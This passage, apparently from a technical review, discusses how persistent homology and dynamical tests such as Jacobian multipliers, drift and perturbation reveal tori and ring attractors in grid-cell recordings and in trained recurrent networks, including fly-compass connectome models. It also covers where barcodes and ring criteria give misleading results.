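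Selecting cells by their hexagonal patterns raises another concern, because perfectly regular patterns with the same spacing imply a torus. Real spikes are less predictable. When di Sarra and colleagues shifted each spike by a random amount, the torus disappeared once the typical shift reached 103 to 484 ms, depending on the module, while the hexagonal patterns hardly changed. The torus in the box therefore also depends on the relative timing of spikes, which was not used to select the cells. They attribute part of this dependence to brain rhythms that raise and lower the cells' firing together.

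In recordings of mice running on a wheel, Hermansen and colleagues grouped cells by their correlations alone, without selecting them by position in a room. They found a torus in one group of 211 cells, even though the mouse could only run forwards or backwards. One-dimensional running can still reveal both loops of a torus, because a path that winds diagonally around it can pass near every point. This is better evidence than a ring found on a back-and-forth track, because the torus's two loops do not come from the structure of the task.

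Position on the torus also tracked variables that the analysis did not use. In virtual reality, the experimenters halved the visual movement for each turn of the wheel, so the mice had to run farther to cover the same virtual distance. The path on the torus became longer in 14 of 15 groups. The researchers had selected most of these groups because their activity resembled a hexagonal torus, so they do not show how often a torus occurs. However, the selection did not require the path to lengthen.

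Gardner and colleagues also found that each cell kept roughly the same place on the torus across conditions. They computed the torus separately in each condition and then aligned the axes. Between the box and the track, the cells' preferred positions moved by an average of 31.5°, compared with about 136° when the researchers shuffled the cells' identities. Between the box and sleep, the positions moved by about 30° in the modules that had a torus. A torus produced by chance would be unlikely to put the cells in matching places each time.

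But stable positions do not prove that the torus closes in the full activity. If a cell consistently fires more in one of its firing fields than in another, the full population activity differs between places that correspond to the same point on the ideal torus. Keeping only six components could remove that difference and join parts of an open sheet. To check for this in a waking rat, an analyst could average the full population activity at places one grid spacing apart and compare the distance between those averages with the distance between two averages from the same place.

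## Trained recurrent networks: a ring shape and a ring attractor

In the recordings of head direction cells, activity that strays from the ring seems to return to it, but measurement noise alone would look the same, so it is unclear whether the ring attracts activity. Trained recurrent networks avoid this problem. The activity of their hidden units at each step depends on the current input and on the units' activity one step earlier. An analyst can read every unit exactly, switch off the input, put the units into any state and run the network from there.

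The analyst can test the shape of the activity and its dynamics separately, and the results sometimes disagree. Some networks store a heading well on a loop that a barcode does not detect, and others keep their loop but lose the heading.

### Tests that need access to the network

A barcode of hidden states describes only where the states lie at the sampled moments, so the analyst has to run the network to learn about its dynamics. The analyst can give the network a heading, remove the input and measure how far the stored heading drifts. The analyst can also push the state off the loop and check whether it comes back, and at what angle.

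For very small pushes, a calculation can replace the experiment. The Jacobian $J$, a matrix derived from the network's update rule, gives the effect of one time step on a small displacement $\delta$ from a state that would otherwise stay put:

$$\delta_{t+1}=J\,\delta_t$$

In certain directions, a step multiplies the displacement by a number $\lambda$, the multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.9, 35 percent of the displacement remains after ten steps. With a multiplier of 1, the displacement stays the same, and with a multiplier above 1, it grows. A ring attractor has a multiplier of 1 along the ring and multipliers well below 1 in every direction across it.

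| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode of the hidden states | the states form a loop | whether they would stay on it |
| Drift after the input stops | the network stores the angle for that long | whether a disturbed state returns |
| Pushing states off the loop | the loop attracts nearby states | whether states stay put along the loop |
| Jacobian multipliers | attraction across the loop and persistence along it | larger pushes, and parts of the loop that the analyst did not examine |

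The *CANNs* toolkit offers persistent homology and a search for fixed points (states that the network leaves unchanged), and presents the two methods as complementary.

### The fly-compass networks

*Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, October 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, combines several of these tests. For each of four flies, Yad and Nabila took the 409 to 434 neurons of the head direction circuit from the fly's connectome, or wiring map, and built a network with the same connections. Training adjusted the output strength of each neuron or each cell type, along with the weights that carry the cue in and the heading out.

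Each network received a heading for five steps and then had to hold it. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors between 0.3° and 1.6° over 40 steps.

The cue consisted of the heading's cosine and sine, so it returns to its starting value after a full turn. Because the network responds continuously to its input, even an untrained network's states would trace a closed curve just after the cue. Yad and Nabila's result is informative because they found a ring 95 steps later. By then, the curve would have shrunk to a point or collapsed onto a few states in a network that did not retain the heading.

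They publicly registered their rule for a ring before running this analysis. The rule uses the activity of the EPG neurons, which track the fly's heading, for 64 cued headings. The first two principal components must explain at least 70 percent of the variance, and the longest H1 bar must have a persistence above 0.3 and be at least three times as long as the second longest.

A second rule concerns the return to the ring. It compares the two largest multipliers, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, at the settled states of eight headings:

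$$\frac{\log\lambda_2}{\log\lambda_1}\geq 5$$

If $\lambda_1$ corresponds to the direction along the ring and $\lambda_2$ to the slowest direction across it, states return to the ring at least five times as fast as they drift along it.

Of the 36 trained networks, 31 met both rules. All 18 networks with a separate strength for each neuron passed, as did 13 of the 18 with one strength per cell type. In a pilot with one fly's wiring, two components explained almost all the variance in the EPG neurons, so the reduction discarded very little. The test did not include the other cell types.

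The evidence that states return to the ring is weaker than the evidence for the ring itself. Yad and Nabila inferred the return from the multipliers and did not push any states off the ring. Their rule also compares the speed of the return with the speed of the drift, so a very slow return can pass if the drift is even slower. In the four pilot networks with real wiring, $\lambda_2$ was between 0.976 and 0.997. At those values, a displacement would take 29 to about 230 steps to shrink by half, which is slow for networks tested over 40 steps.

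The formula also has a problem when $\lambda_1$ exceeds 1, because $\log \lambda_1$ is then positive and the ratio cannot reach 5. Yet all four networks built from one fly's wiring with cell-type strengths had $\lambda_1$ between 1.008 and 1.021, and three of them passed. The analysis presumably counted a multiplier above 1 as no drift, even though such a multiplier means that small differences between states grow.

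A control experiment gives another reason to keep the tests separate. Silencing the inhibitory Δ7 neurons made 26 of the 31 networks fail and increased the error in all 31. But in the pilot, one silenced network still had a ring with a persistence of 0.51, even though its heading error was 82.5°, close to the 90° expected by chance. Another passed both rules with an error of 46°. A barcode does not record which heading each state represents, so a ring can survive even if the headings are in the wrong places on it.

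### Closed loops that fail the ring rule

The pilot also produced the opposite mismatch, in which networks held a heading but failed the ring rule. Yad and Nabila trained six networks on maximally shuffled wiring, in which they had moved 70 percent of the connections. These networks held a heading for 200 steps with errors of 3.6° to 9.3°, compared with 4.4° to 18.0° for the networks with real wiring. The shuffled networks' states formed a distorted loop when plotted, but none of the six passed the ring rule. Six more networks with milder shuffling also failed. In all 12, the longest H1 bar had a persistence of 0.00.

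A closed loop can fail the rule in several ways. The table applies it to 64 points on simple shapes:

| Shape | Longest bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 1, evenly spaced | 0.10 to 1.76 | passes |
| The same circle at one sixth of the size | 0.02 to 0.29 | fails, persistence 0.28 |
| Ellipse 2 long and 0.3 wide | 0.10 to 0.31 | fails, persistence 0.22 |
| Circle of radius 1 with no points along 130° of it | none | fails |

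The threshold of 0.3 is a fixed length, so a perfect but small ring fails unless the analyst first puts all networks on a common scale. A thin loop fails because its two sides link up soon after the loop closes. A loop pinched in the middle can fail the requirement that the longest bar be at least three times as long as the second, because it splits into two loops when the narrow part links up, and these may be similar in size.

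A persistence of 0.00 suggests gaps in the loop, because a small or thin loop without gaps usually leaves a short bar. Some neighbouring headings in the shuffled networks may have been farther apart than the loop was wide, so triangles had already filled the hole by the time the loop closed. The published values are not enough to confirm this.

Filling such a gap in neural recordings requires more recorded data, but in an artificial network the analyst can simply cue 640 headings instead of 64. The states change continuously with the cue, so the new points would fill the gap, and a loop with a real opening should then produce a bar. A gap could still remain where the states change very steeply, for example if the states for two nearly identical headings drift to different places after the cue.

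Yad and Nabila instead added two exploratory measures, because persistent homology missed the distorted loops. The first is how much the states' distance from the loop's centre varies, which was 0.17 for real wiring and 0.50 to 0.54 for maximally shuffled wiring. The second is the winding number, which counts how many times the states circle the centre as the cued heading makes one full turn. Of the 36 main networks, 35 had a winding number of 1.

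The winding number tolerates distortion, but it depends on the heading labels, which set the order of the states. The calculation joins the last state to the first, however far apart they are, so the 100-point line, wrapped into a horseshoe, would also get a winding number of 1. This matters little for the fly networks, because the cue guarantees that the curve closes.

### Changing every weight by 1 percent

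The ring rule separated real from shuffled wiring, but it did not predict how well a network would tolerate damage. When Yad and Nabila raised or lowered all the weights of a trained network by 1 percent without retraining it, the error rose from below 1° to between 10.3° and 27.9°. A 2 percent change raised it to between 20.5° and 50.9°. In the pilot, the shuffled networks, which had distorted loops, were about as sensitive as the networks with round rings.

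The update rule shows why such a small change matters. Near a settled state, each update leaves half of a displacement in place and passes the other half through the weights. If the weights multiply the displacement by $\rho$, and each time step consists of two updates, the multiplier for a whole step is

$$\lambda=\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho\right)^2$$

Holding a heading requires $\rho=1$. Raising every weight by 1 percent increases $\rho$ to 1.01 and $\lambda$ to about 1.01, so small differences between headings grow by about 49 percent over 40 steps. Lowering every weight by 1 percent shrinks these differences by about 33 percent over the same period. Both estimates assume that the same units remain active throughout.

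Adding noise during training made the networks more robust to weight changes but less precise. At the highest noise level, the error with unchanged weights rose from 0.6° to 21.4°, while the error after a 5 percent reduction in the weights fell from 67° to 22°. The fragility therefore comes partly from training without noise and may not be a property of the fly's wiring.

### A closed curve with only a few stable headings

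*Back to the Continuous Attractor* explains why the ring usually survives a small change that destroys the perfect balance along it. A slight change in the update rule makes the states on the ring drift. But if states off the ring return much faster than this drift, they still end up on a closed curve close to the original ring. A theorem guarantees this for smooth systems and sufficiently small changes.

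The motion along the curve does change. Unless the states now circulate as in an oscillator, they drift towards stable fixed points. Between two neighbouring stable points, the drift reverses at a saddle, a fixed point that attracts states from off the curve and repels those on it. The curve therefore has as many saddles as stable points. In one test, random changes to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly compass replaced the continuous ring with between 2 and 12 fixed points.

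Such a network can perform well for a while. The average error after $t$ steps is at most $t$ times the highest drift speed. If no state drifts by more than 0.05° per step, the average error after 40 steps is at most 2°, however few stable points there are. In the long run, each heading ends at a stable point, and the average error depends only on the number and spacing of these points.

A barcode can miss the loss even after it is complete. Suppose all headings have settled onto evenly spaced stable points on a circle of radius 1, with the saddles midway between them:

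| Stable points | H1 bar | Fly-compass ring rule | Average heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.77 to 1.85 | passes | 11° |
| 4 | 1.41 to 2.00 | passes | 22.5° |
| 3 | none | fails | 30° |

A network that could store only four directions would therefore still count as having a ring. An analyst who also checked the bars that represent separate pieces would see that 64 headings had merged into four points, but only after the states had settled and only if noise did not keep moving them around the curve.

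*Back to the Continuous Attractor* also tests networks trained either to remember a target on a circle or to track a heading by adding up turns. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units, and noise was added to their states during training. The paper runs each trained network without input, keeps the slow parts of its paths, fits a closed curve through them and looks for places where the motion along the curve reverses. The most common result was a ring with alternating stable points and saddles. The slowest multiplier fluctuated around the value for no drift, with a gap between it and the next slowest.

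Networks with similar errors over the 256 steps of training could have very different errors later. The long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. A less common solution was a slow torus on which each remembered angle had its own small cycle. A barcode of this torus would show two loops instead of one, although the network still stored a single angle.

The theory and the fly-compass results are compatible, even though the theory describes continuous attractors as functionally robust and the fly networks failed after a 1 percent change in their weights. The theory relates the error to the speed of the drift, but it does not specify how much drift a given change in the weights causes. In the fly networks, an error of 10° to 28° within 40 steps implies a top drift speed of at least 0.25° to 0.7° per step. Doubling the change in the weights roughly doubled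 the error, as expected if the drift is proportional to the change.

The fly networks are less certain to have kept their closed curve after the change. The theorem requires states to return quickly to the ring, but in one pilot network $\lambda_2$ was 0.997, which means a slow return. By the earlier formula, raising the weights by 1 percent would raise $\lambda_2$ to about 1.007, so displacements across the ring could start to grow. Yad and Nabila measured the heading error of the altered networks but not their topology. A barcode of the altered states would show whether the ring had disappeared or the headings had only drifted along it.

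The preprint also reports a test for drift in 15 living flies, based on imaging of EPG neurons. Over 40 seconds, the offset between the neural compass and the fly's heading had a mean squared change of 40.4 square radians in darkness and 5.2 with a bright visual cue. The larger change in darkness could reflect slow drift along a ring that vision normally corrects, but errors in adding up turns would have the same effect. When the flies were not turning, the difference between darkness and the bright cue was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a simulated network, the experimenter can eliminate errors in adding up turns by setting the turning input to exactly zero.

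### The same torus from different wiring

The shape of a network's activity is also weak evidence of the wiring that produced it. Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, simulated 100 grid cells that received input from 225 cells tuned to position. The connections from the input cells changed with experience, while those among the grid cells stayed fixed. The fixed connections formed a torus in one version, a ring in another and an open stripe in a third. A fourth version had no connections among the grid cells.

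All three kinds of wiring produced similar hexagonal firing patterns with a shared orientation. To test the topology, the researchers averaged each grid cell's activity at 625 positions in the central part of the arena, which gave 625 points with one coordinate per cell. The Betti numbers were (1,2,1), the same as a torus, in 76 of 100 simulations with torus wiring and 82 of 100 with ring wiring. The average barcode for stripe wiring also matched a torus.

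Benas and colleagues strengthened the evidence for a torus by examining the surroundings of each point as well as the Betti numbers. With each of the three kinds of wiring, more than 90 percent of the points lay on a locally two-dimensional surface with no edge nearby. This is evidence against the sphere with two attached circles, which is one-dimensional along the circles. Counting holes modulo 2 and modulo 3 gave almost identical results, which rules out a Klein bottle, a closed surface whose hole counts match those of a torus modulo 2 but not modulo 3.

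Without connections among the grid cells, the activity looked like a sheet with an edge. A ring of connections, together with the positional input, was enough to produce a torus of activity. A torus in recorded grid cells therefore does not prove that the cells are wired as a torus.

These simulated cells received positional input throughout and did not have to track position from movement. The torus therefore does not show that any version could hold a position once the input stopped.

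### A loop that the network does not hold as a ring

In navigation networks, a loop and an attractor can differ within one model. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) trained a simulated agent to run along a linear track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials nothing marked the zone, so the agent had to work out where it was from its speed. At the end of the track, it jumped back to the start.

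The activity of the main network's 512 hidden units, plotted on its first two principal components, followed a loop as the agent moved along the track. Hawes and Nolan also plotted the activity with CEBRA and reported a similar low-dimensional representation. This comparison is visual and does not test for an H1 loop in either plot.

The task itself could cause the activity to form a loop, because the agent goes straight from the end of the track to the start, and both ends lie inside a "black box" where the network receives the same signal. The underlying variable is still a position on a line. As with the repeated passes along the 100-point line, a method that pairs successive moments would join the two ends even if the hidden states there were far apart.

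Hawes and Nolan started from 1,000 states that occurred during normal behaviour and searched for nearby states that hardly changed from one step to the next. With the speed input set to zero, the stable states before the reward zone formed an approximate line attractor, so the network could keep its location while the agent stood still. When the agent moved, there was instead a single stable point ahead of its current location, which drew the activity forwards. Neither the line attractor nor this moving point is a ring attractor.

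The difference is clearer in a second model, whose speed was never zero during training. When the researchers set its speed to zero, its activity left its usual path and the information about location was lost. Activity recorded while the agent was moving would not have revealed this.

Hawes and Nolan also tested whether the network uses the plane in which the loop appears. They fixed the first two principal components at chosen values while the agent ran. The agent did not stop anywhere when they used values that normally occur far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when they used values from just before or inside the zone. This intervention provides direct evidence that the two components guide behaviour, which a barcode or a CEBRA plot could not provide.

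But the computation depends on more than two components. The sixth component explained only 4.1 percent of the variance, yet holding it at zero cut the reward on unmarked trials by 93 percent. A low-dimensional plot can therefore show the loop correctly and still omit activity that the task depends on.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, took a topological approach to a similar problem. They trained networks of 4,096 units to track position in a square arena from velocity. In some networks, which they call leaky, each unit kept a fraction of its previous activity at every step.

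They averaged each unit's activity at each position, kept the central part of the arena and removed units whose activity hardly varied. They then reduced the data to seven principal components, which are enough for an ideal grid torus because it fits into six dimensions, and computed barcodes from cosine distances. In the leaky networks, several loops and cavities lasted longer than those in shuffled data and longer than the corresponding ones in ordinary networks.

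Zhang and colleagues describe the result as stable torus attractors, but the barcodes support only the narrower claim that the average activity at different positions has persistent loops and cavities. To compare the two kinds of network, they averaged the lengths of the three longest bars for each kind of hole. A torus has only two loops and one cavity, so these averages include bars that don't correspond to either, and they can rise even when the Betti numbers are not (1,2,1).

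The claim of stability needs evidence beyond the barcodes, because they come from activity recorded while velocity input was driving the network. One could set the velocity to zero at many positions and check whether each state stays where it is, then push the states off the supposed torus and check whether they return to it. In the simulations by Benas and colleagues, spatial input helped to create a torus, so a torus in driven activity is not enough to show stability.

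Networks like these would also allow a full test of a contrastive embedding. The analyst would compute one barcode from the embedding and one from the hidden states at the same moments. If only the embedding had a loop, the analyst would compare the hidden states at the two ends of its closing link to see whether the encoder had joined them, as it did with the 100-point line. If both had a loop, the analyst would switch off the input and follow states from all around the loop. In a ring attractor, these states would stay at or near where they started, including those on either side of the closing link.
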